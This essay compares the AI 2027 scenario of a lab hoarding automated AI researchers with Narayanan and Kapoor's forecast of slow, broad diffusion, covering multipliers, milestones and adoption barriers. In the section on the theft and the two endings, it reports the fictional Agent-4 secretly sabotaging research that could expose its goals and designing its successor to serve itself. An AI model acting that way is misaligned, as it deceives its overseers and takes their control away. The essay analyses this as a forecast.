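# Forecasts of a lab that keeps its AI researchers to itself, and forecasts of slow, broad spread

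## What the two kinds of forecast are about

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and who will get to use the best systems. Two widely read texts from April 2025 give very different answers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes, with dates, a scenario in which a leading American company uses its best AI systems for AI research, keeps them in-house, and within about a year has AI that outdoes humans at every mental task. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades. They still think AI will matter, since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

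### How an AI model gets better

The AI models in these forecasts are large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the network. The developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text, using a body of writing about the size of the internet, and then trains it to follow instructions. After that, the developer has it practice tasks such as coding problems and rewards it for success, which is called reinforcement learning. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough chips can run the model.

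A developer can make its next model better by using more computing power, or compute, which means running more chips for longer. *AI 2027* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly seventy times the roughly 3 × 10²³ used for its predecessor, GPT-3. The developer can also use better data, such as text, worked examples from paid experts, or practice problems that other models write. Or its researchers can find better algorithms, meaning training methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less.

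Compute comes from chip factories and power stations, which take money and years to build. Algorithms come from research, which an AI system might do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, drawing on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce compute. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, look for bugs and build datasets. The same people often do some of both. Current AI systems help most with the engineering, especially writing code. A fully automated AI researcher would do the work of the people who design, build and test AI models, including the judgment about what to try next, which researchers call taste.

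Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps more with building the next. Some writers use the term even while humans direct the work, and others only once humans are no longer involved. In 1964, I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would lead to an "intelligence explosion". A software intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

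The progress multiplier is the number of times faster AI improves than it would if its developers had no AI help. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply it to algorithms only. If a company makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would otherwise have taken a week and a half, its multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier also reflects the time that experiments take to run, so a tool that writes code ten times faster can raise it only slightly above 1. A multiplier on algorithms overstates the gain in AI progress as a whole, because Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of current progress to algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, a multiplier of 1.5 on the algorithmic half gives an overall speed of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.25 times the speed without AI help.

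A high multiplier can also be short-lived. Suppose that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has halved every year, and that automation then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits in five to ten years, AI researchers working a hundred times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how fast progress goes and how far it gets.

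Researchers use two main measures to track how fast AI models improve. A capabilities index combines a model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. A task horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, publishes the horizon figures that both camps discuss.

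### Using a model before selling it

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use that model. The research group Apollo Research defines it more narrowly in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), as access for the developing organization alone, but a lab may well keep using a model for its own research after putting it on sale. Staff usually get a model before the public does, and some models never go on sale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study of the European Union's AI law, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did.

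Developers may delay a model's release for practical or competitive reasons. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes such testing as the focus of many companies' safety policies. Serving customers also takes up chips that could run experiments. Toner and colleagues point out that the more a company's competitive edge depends on automated research, the longer it may choose to keep its best model to itself. But developers also want revenue and fear losing customers to companies that do sell their models.

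A company may have several motives for withholding a model, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds a model that could help hackers and might be able to copy itself onto other machines. The company cites the danger, but *AI 2027* adds that it really wants to concentrate on its own research. It therefore helps to define hoarding without reference to motive, as keeping the strongest research models for internal use for months or longer while outsiders get weaker ones. That definition covers both a long safety review and a plan to deny competitors access. The six months that OpenAI held GPT-4 before release are a borderline case.

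An open-weight model is the opposite of a hoarded one. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it, and the developer cannot take it back afterwards. In between, a company may admit a few vetted customers, sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or sell a version with the riskiest abilities blocked. A "released" model can therefore mean quite different things.

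### From a model on sale to a changed economy

People can have access to a model before they use it in their work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is useful in most industries and needs many follow-on inventions before it delivers its benefits. They distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods and the abilities that come with them, from innovation, the building of products on top of those methods. Adoption and diffusion follow, as the technology spreads into everyday use by people, firms and governments. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law scholars recommend one another's work, gives an example from legal practice. A new version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms start using the tool.

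The steps from invention to economic effect take different amounts of time and are measured differently. A factory owner who bought electric motors still had to reorganize the factory around them, an analogy Narayanan used in slides for a World Bank conference. Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, and surveys measure how many people use it. Neither measures output or wages, so a forecaster who expects rapid invention and one who expects slow diffusion can look at different numbers and both be right.

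### What a forecast of this kind claims

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated, concrete story of how events could unfold. It presents one likely path, not a certainty. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. Each added detail makes such a story less likely to come true in full. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the date, the role of government and whether the AI's goals go wrong. They then filled in details they knew to be improbable, such as the exact goals the AI acquires, which he recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

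A forecast that follows the most likely course of events can also be more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland asked his host to imagine a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. A writer who picks the most probable outcome month by month will never include a wild event, but over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events. The team also wrote two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were.

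The year in the title of AI 2027 is often misunderstood. It was the forecasters' most likely year, or mode, for the arrival of the AI they describe, not their median, the date by which they saw a 50% chance that it would have arrived. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over all later years and the possibility of "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2029, so 2029 is the median. The forecaster also sees an 80% chance that the AI will not arrive in 2027. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this lopsided shape because an arrival can come only a little earlier than expected but a great deal later.

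The start date in the AI 2027 scenario is a mode, while the speed of progress after it is close to a median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the authors' medians, when the scenario was published, for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, advised readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". For the climb during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, the authors gave roughly their median guess and thought that it could plausibly go five times faster or slower.

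Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what they call the "median outcome", attach no probabilities to it, and decline to write a dated story. Their essay describes present AI, makes a prediction, and recommends how to treat the technology. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they report that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what 2027 will look like, and that their answer is pretty much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they reply that people and institutions can still steer towards very different futures, and that a dated scenario makes sense only within the other camp's way of thinking. A fair comparison therefore sets their decades against 2028 and 2031, not against the year in the title *AI 2027*. Even then, one side is dating the arrival of a kind of AI system and the other is dating its effects.

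### Two questions, four combinations

The two texts address at least two questions, though readers often compare them only by speed. One question is how fast AI improves, and the other is whether one lab holds the best versions or many people can use them. Answering one doesn't settle the other, so four combinations are possible.

| | One lab holds the best models | Many people can use the best models |
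|---|---|---|
| **AI improves fast** | A company's AI researchers make a year's progress in a few months, while its customers get last year's model. | Rival companies overtake one another every few weeks, and each sells its newest model, or publishes the weights, at once. |
| **AI improves slowly** | Models get a little better each year, but a developer lets only its own staff and a few vetted customers use the best one. | Models get a little better each year, and any business can rent the latest one as it rents office software. |

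*AI 2027* starts outside the top left-hand cell but ends up in it. Early in the story, OpenBrain sells its best model because competitors, one of them with an open-weight model, have caught up with its previous one. It first holds a model back in January 2027. A real industry could also move into that cell, and back out of it.

*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to place because Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with slow diffusion, which the table doesn't cover. They reject a sudden takeoff in AI abilities, which seems to put the paper at the bottom right. But they write in their guide that they expect gradual effects even if abilities keep advancing rapidly, so their forecast could also hold in the top right cell, where progress is quick and models are on sale to everyone. It would be undermined if improvement inside a company were enough to overcome the obstacles outside it.

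People confuse the two questions partly because faster AI research can widen the gap between a company's internal and public models even if its secrecy policy stays the same. If a company always uses a new model in-house for six months before selling it, its customers are six months behind at the ordinary pace of research. If research then goes three times as fast and the company keeps its six-month rule, they are eighteen months behind, measured at the ordinary pace. Toner and colleagues raise the possibility of such a growing gap. But a company can keep its best model private for years without making that model or its successor improve any faster.

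## The forecast of a lab that keeps its automated researchers to itself

Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented OpenBrain, the company at the center of *AI 2027*, to avoid singling out a real firm. They imagine its competitors three to nine months behind it. DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, trails by about six months in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain wants to beat both China and its American competitors, and in late 2025 it bets that automating more of its own research will help it move faster. Most of its later choices about what to sell and what to withhold follow from that bet.

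### What OpenBrain uses and what it sells

OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, is good at its job because the company aims for that skill, it has a great deal of its own code to train on, and a computer can easily check whether a program works. By early 2026, with Agent-1's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. It soon starts selling Agent-1, because several competitors now match or beat Agent-0, the older model it has on sale. When the competitors close in again late in 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

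So during 2026 a customer can buy something close to OpenBrain's best. But in a footnote, the authors say a gap between what OpenBrain has and what it sells began to open in the same period. AI safety researchers had warned for years that skill at AI research was the most dangerous ability to watch for, because a company could use it in-house to advance faster than people could follow. OpenBrain cites that same danger as a reason to tell the public less.

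In January 2027, Agent-2 becomes the first model that OpenBrain holds back from release. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts, its research taste is about as good as that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, and it triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain cites the model's danger and wants to concentrate on research, but it also has practical reasons to wait. Further training is still producing large gains, so there is no natural point to release a product, and a delay of a few months between internal results and release is normal.

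In *AI 2027*, only a small group called the silo knows all that Agent-2 can do. It consists of 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment, the effort to make the models' goals match what people intend. Chinese spies have also infiltrated the group.

In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House's National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. In AI 2027, the reason is that only the executive branch could stop the company in time, and officials would take it badly if they found out for themselves. The White House can also help, such as by cutting red tape, overriding state laws or slowing down competitors. OpenBrain therefore hides its best models from the public and most of the government, but briefs the President and his advisors.

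In AI 2027, Agent-3 arrives in March 2027. It writes code better than any human engineer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This workforce raises the pace of algorithmic progress to only four times normal, because experiments still take time to run and extra coding has diminishing returns. Because OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house, its safety team spends less effort on preventing misuse by customers and more on whether the model is developing goals of its own.

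By May, OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 and has no plans to do so soon. Some officials see an advantage in this, since workers can't lose their jobs to a model that employers can't buy. The British government knows nothing about the models, because OpenBrain had promised the British AI safety institute access before deployment but had defined deployment as release to outsiders. Any real company whose commitments begin at release could use the same loophole.

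In June the multiplier reaches 10. OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. The few human researchers who still contribute matter mostly for their taste, and research would slow by half without them.

In July, trailing American companies start to sell models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releasing Agent-3-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate Agent-3. It costs a tenth as much to run, so that serving customers doesn't take chips away from research, and it still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain keeps the weights on its own servers. Outside evaluators, who get the model one week before release, find that someone who had the weights could retrain it to help amateurs design a biological weapon.

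In August the multiplier is 25, and the White House gives America's closest intelligence allies limited access to some copies of Agent-3. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed. The company makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

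| When | Best model in-house | Algorithmic progress, relative to no AI help | Best OpenBrain model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× | Agent-0, then Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4× | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | 10× | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25× | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× | Agent-3-mini |

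The first half of 2027 shows how much a short delay can matter. If the multiplier is 3 in January and February, 4 from March to May, and 10 in June, OpenBrain makes 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 28 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in half a year. The American companies that catch up with its January model in July are only about six months behind on the calendar, well within the three to nine months that the authors assumed at the start.

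### The theft and the two endings

OpenBrain's secrecy doesn't work against China. DeepCent's models are worse at research, so the Chinese government has a strong reason to steal OpenBrain's, and the weights become more valuable as the models speed up research more. Stealing Agent-1 would increase research speed by almost 50%, but China's leaders expect to get only one chance, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 in less than two hours, taking around 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers.

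DeepCent then uses Agent-2 for its own research. In August it is two months behind OpenBrain and is moving at about half of OpenBrain's pace, the Slower pace being mainly due to having less compute. Before the theft, OpenBrain could have slowed down for a while without losing its lead, but now a pause of a few months might put China ahead.

In October, OpenBrain's safety team has evidence, though no proof, that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research that could expose its real goals. A joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally, and the forecast has one ending for each answer. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. All of this happens inside OpenBrain, where about ten human alignment researchers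 face hundreds of thousands of copies of a model that is better at alignment research than they are.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, the US government pools the compute of the leading American projects, and outside researchers join the safety work. They switch to models whose written reasoning people can read, which lets them catch the models' bad intentions early. The committee ends up in control of a superintelligence and only then releases it to the public. Its members use their power mostly well, which AI 2027 presents as good fortune. A later section covers the forecast of how AI gets from the laboratory to control over armies and factories.

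Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a two- or three-month pause being long enough, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that felt realistic. Even in the slowdown ending, he said, the company can't be very confident that its AI is safe. In both endings, then, the length of the lead limits how much care the leading company can take.

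### Where the milestones and multipliers come from

The story's speed in 2027 rests on a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which covers the period from automated coding to superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast* defines four milestones. A superhuman coder is an AI that lets a company use 5% of its compute to run thirty agents for every human researcher, each of which finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for all research work, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher, measured in doublings. Artificial superintelligence is similarly far above the best human professional in every kind of mental work.

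AI 2027 conditions its whole forecast on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. That date comes largely from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings keep getting quicker, an AI in March 2027 could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the original model gave 45% weight to a steady doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a lengthening one.

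The assumed doubling time makes a big difference. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40, months, after which the horizon has no upper limit. Lifland thinks the curve has to bend upwards like this at some point, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon. He says one of the method's biggest limitations is that nobody knows how to set the shape of that bend.

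For each step from March 2027 on, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how many years human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more training compute. They then guess how much the AI available at each milestone speeds up research, and a simulation moves the speed-up gradually from one level to the next.

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the story | Algorithmic progress, relative to no AI help | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) |
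|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Assumed: March 2027 | March 2027 | 5× | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25× | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250× | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000× | – |

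The fivefold speed-up for a superhuman coder is much smaller than the speed-up in coding itself. Thirty times the speed, thirty times the workers and the best coder's skill might together make coding a hundred times faster, but researchers also have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to do next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate how much unlimited coding would help a company use its scarce chips. The company could put all its compute behind its most promising team at a given moment (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). But thousands of copies of one model would share its blind spots, which could slow the work (0.8 to 1). The factors combine to 5.8, which they round down to 5, though the story itself uses 4.

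For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried the same approach and got 417, which seemed too high to them, so they relied on surveys. One calculation starts with researchers who work thirty times faster on the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. From small informal polls, they guessed that having less compute would cut research speed to 22% of what it would otherwise be, which gives 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one, then took off perhaps half because the copies would all think alike, which gave 26.

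The other calculation uses estimates from five current or former employees of leading AI companies of how much faster overall AI progress would be with thirty fast copies of every staff member. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, averaging about 5. Since only half of progress comes from algorithms, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality as before. This gave 24, and they settled on 25.

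The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The six respondents to the poll on slower research with less compute were all AI safety researchers, and the authors lowered the answer because people at leading companies depend more on compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about these weaknesses. They call the estimate for copies that think alike a wild guess, and in a disclaimer added in December 2025 they say the whole forecast rests heavily on intuitive judgment.

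The estimate that humans would need 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher is based on the assumption that they need ten years of work to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to build one as good as its best. Cumulative effort then grows by a factor of 1.5 between those two milestones, from 10 to 15. The next milestone is twice as far away, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34, which takes 19 more years. With a multiplier that climbs from 25 to 250, that work would take about four months. But if the step from median to best takes ten years instead of five, effort has to grow from 20 to 80, which would take humans 60 years instead of 19.

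FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, mostly gave slower estimates than Kokotajlo and Lifland, though both forecast very fast progress. Its four forecasters expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher to take 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three of them expected the next step to take a year, again compared with 0.3.

The story also reaches superintelligence four months before the supplement's median date. Lifland told AXRP that the supplement influenced how the story spaced out its milestones, but that the authors wrote it late and mainly to explain their reasoning. Making the story's takeoff half as fast would have required a lot of rewriting. He also said that the team's two forecasts are linked. If AI can fully automate coding as early as 2027, that would suggest that each advance takes relatively little compute and few new ideas, so the later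 steps should also go quickly. If automated coding arrives in 2035 instead, the climb that follows may take longer than a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the team's original model and puts full automation of coding about three to five years later.

### Why a company would hold back its best agents

A good researcher is worth more to an AI company than to most of its customers. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain's algorithms improve, so the next model comes sooner and is better, and that model speeds up the one after it. A customer who rents Agent-2 to write business software pays OpenBrain but takes chips away from that research. The larger the speed-up, the more progress OpenBrain loses by using chips for customers, so it sells Agent-1, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, but keeps Agent-2 to itself.

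OpenBrain can also pursue research and revenue at the same time. In 2026 it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on compute, so it can't ignore its customers. In 2027 it keeps selling older models, and later a small copy of a newer one, while its best models do research. Whenever competitors catch up with what it sells, it can release something better that it has held back. In this forecast, the company can therefore hoard its best models and still release a steady flow of impressive products, and outsiders who judge it by those products would underestimate it.

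In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo added political motives for secrecy. He guessed that companies typically had a new ability in-house for three to nine months before they announced it, and he predicted that the leaders of a project with human-level AI would try to extend that period. They would worry about a public backlash and about competitors racing harder once they knew what was possible, and they might also fear being shut down. He compared them to the managers of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut the project's funding.

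Kokotajlo also thinks secrets will become easier to keep. Automated research can go on with only a few dozen people knowing about it, whereas a conventional project needs many employees, any of whom can object and talk to a journalist. Those in charge would also have good reason to tell the White House. Kokotajlo argues that the President will regard a whistleblower as a traitor if he already knows about the research and has agreed that the technology must stay out of Chinese hands.

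A lead of a few months then becomes a large lead in abilities, which the summary on the AI 2027 website lists among the scenario's main lessons. This applies between rivals as well as between a company and its customers. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so DeepCent's two-month lag equals somewhere between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. DeepCent's own AI researchers are weaker and give it a multiplier of only 10 in August. By November, in the race ending, it is three months behind.

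One objection to this forecast is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips don't multiply as fast as copies of a model. *AI 2027* partly allows for this, so its 300,000 superhuman researchers speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by only about fifty times. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that smarter researchers also get more out of the same chips, and he points out that half of recent progress came from better algorithms. A later section discusses whether AI researchers could keep this up on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If they can't, keeping them in-house still delays customers' access by a few months, but the lab's lead doesn't grow.

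The case for expecting hoarding also depends on the competition. In the story, OpenBrain releases a new model whenever its competitors come close to the one it is selling. It can withhold Agent-2 for half a year only because nobody else sells anything comparable until July. If two or three companies had been level in January 2027, each would have worried about losing customers to the others, and it seems quite possible that Agent-2 would have gone on sale. The rest of the forecast therefore relies on the assumption that OpenBrain leads by three to nine months.

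Kokotajlo says he could also be wrong if the best way to train human-level AI turns out to be letting it learn from millions of conversations with customers, because no company could then build it in secret. He expects secrecy to be feasible if human-level AI arrives within a few years, but says he would be glad to be mistaken.

### Why the authors wrote a story

*AI 2027* is written as a story with a whistleblower, spies, a committee vote and a fictional company, and a critic can object that nobody can derive a detail like a 6–4 vote from a trend line. *AI 2027* acknowledges that predicting superhuman AI is like predicting how a third world war would go, but points out that the US military plays through a war over Taiwan because working out the details turns up questions that an abstract discussion misses. Before publishing, its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play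 companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 people.

They also wanted to be specific enough that others could later check who was right, and they offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that people often claimed AI might take over without working out what that would look like. He thought a concrete version would give them something to build on or argue with.

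These are good reasons to write a scenario, though they don't make this one likely. The authors also cite Kokotajlo's record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario that correctly included American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing. The authors acknowledge that it also got many things wrong, and one mostly successful scenario is weak evidence for a second, more ambitious one. Lifland gave another reason for the format, that a story feels more real than an argument and more people read it to the end. That helps explain why the scenario spread so widely, but vividness is no reason to believe it. The forecast of hoarding depends on the assumptions about the lead, the multiplier and the company's incentives, and it could hold even if the details about the spies and the vote are wrong.

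### Why its authors object to the secrecy they predict

Kokotajlo doesn't want the future he expects. His essay about secret training argues that secrecy leaves too few people to check the AI. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the most powerful system in the world is trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to ignore. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that they did the calculations before going ahead. He expects arguments inside an AI company to have similar stakes but involve fewer calculations and more speculation. He thinks the most likely result is an AI with the wrong goals that the people in charge believe is safe. Even if the AI is safe, he warns, they could use it to take power from everyone else.

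Kokotajlo used to think that openness about advanced AI would set off a race, which the least careful company would win. He now believes that the rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies have whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The argument fits the scenario, in which China has Agent-2 while the public has never heard of it. It is less convincing for rivals without a government's spies, such as American competitors, who might well work harder or copy a method if they learned exactly what the leader's model could do.

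He proposes a compromise in which companies keep the weights but not the facts to themselves:

- A company whose models pass certain benchmark scores would publish the best results it has internally.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model that the company still uses in-house.
- The company would publish its argument that its work is safe, and let its employees criticize it in public without asking for permission.

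Kokotajlo says he is less sure of these particular proposals than of the problem. He admits they would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but thinks that having ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the safety question is worth it.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, not a plan. The group behind it prefers slowing down to racing, but it attached a notice that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and promised that its actual advice would look quite different. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later project by the same group, does recommend a path, so its date shouldn't be read as the group's new forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive.

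## The forecast of slow spread, as with electricity or the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* about two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, but not as a reply. In their September 2025 guide to the paper, they explain that the date came from a symposium. In *AI 2027*, nearly everything important happens inside one company before the public hears of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a company develops it, so in their view a model that nobody outside the lab can use has had little effect so far.

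### A description, a prediction and a prescription

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat it. They describe AI as a tool. They think that treating it as a humanlike mind is inaccurate and gives little help in understanding its effects on society.

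They predict that people and organizations will stay in control throughout the decades that AI takes to transform the economy. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, and more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They point out that work has changed this much before. Most jobs were manual labor before the Industrial Revolution, while many factory workers today monitor assembly lines or program robots.

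They recommend resilience, which means strengthening institutions to absorb shocks nobody foresaw, and they oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that such policies make a shock much more sudden when it does come. By the same reasoning, a lab that hoarded its best models would leave everyone else less prepared for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a study of its own. This matters when comparing their forecast with *AI 2027*, where rivalry between the American and Chinese governments drives much of the plot.

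### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan's slides divide diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start using a product, and adaptation, when organizations and laws change to suit it. With invention and innovation, these make four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
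| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Products must work reliably, not only in demonstrations |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms change slowly |

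Crowding at the invention stage is an old problem in AI. For decades the field sidelined neural networks, the technique behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Chips and money also limit invention, and AI companies' growing reluctance to share what they know may limit it too. If labs stop publishing, each has to rediscover what the others have found, which would slow the field as a whole but could help a lab that was already ahead.

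Some products take much longer to develop than others. A general model can make some, such as translation software, almost trivial to build. But Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improve by acting, collecting data and learning from it, but this took over two decades for cars because developers could not let a car that drove badly learn from crashes on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and a simulation can't stand in for the real thing. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning sector by sector, or even company by company.

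On adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making a product available to millions of people doesn't count as diffusion. In their guide they report that almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can hurt people. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

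Organizations and laws can take the longest to change, and the delay is hard to predict. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. The guide predicts that competition will cancel much of the gain from AI in law and scientific research. If both sides of a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, for instance, neither is better off.

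The stages also affect one another. Narayanan claims in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. If so, the products also improve more slowly when adoption is slow. The claim, if true, would also undermine the forecast of a secretive lab, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

### Why a capable model may still be of little use

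A model may be able to do a task without doing it reliably, meaning nearly every time. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this gap a major barrier to useful AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The gap grows with the length of the task, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't repair its errors. It will complete a 30-step task with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To finish 95% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, a tenfold cut in errors. Travelers will book their own trips if the agent gets the wrong flight almost half the time.

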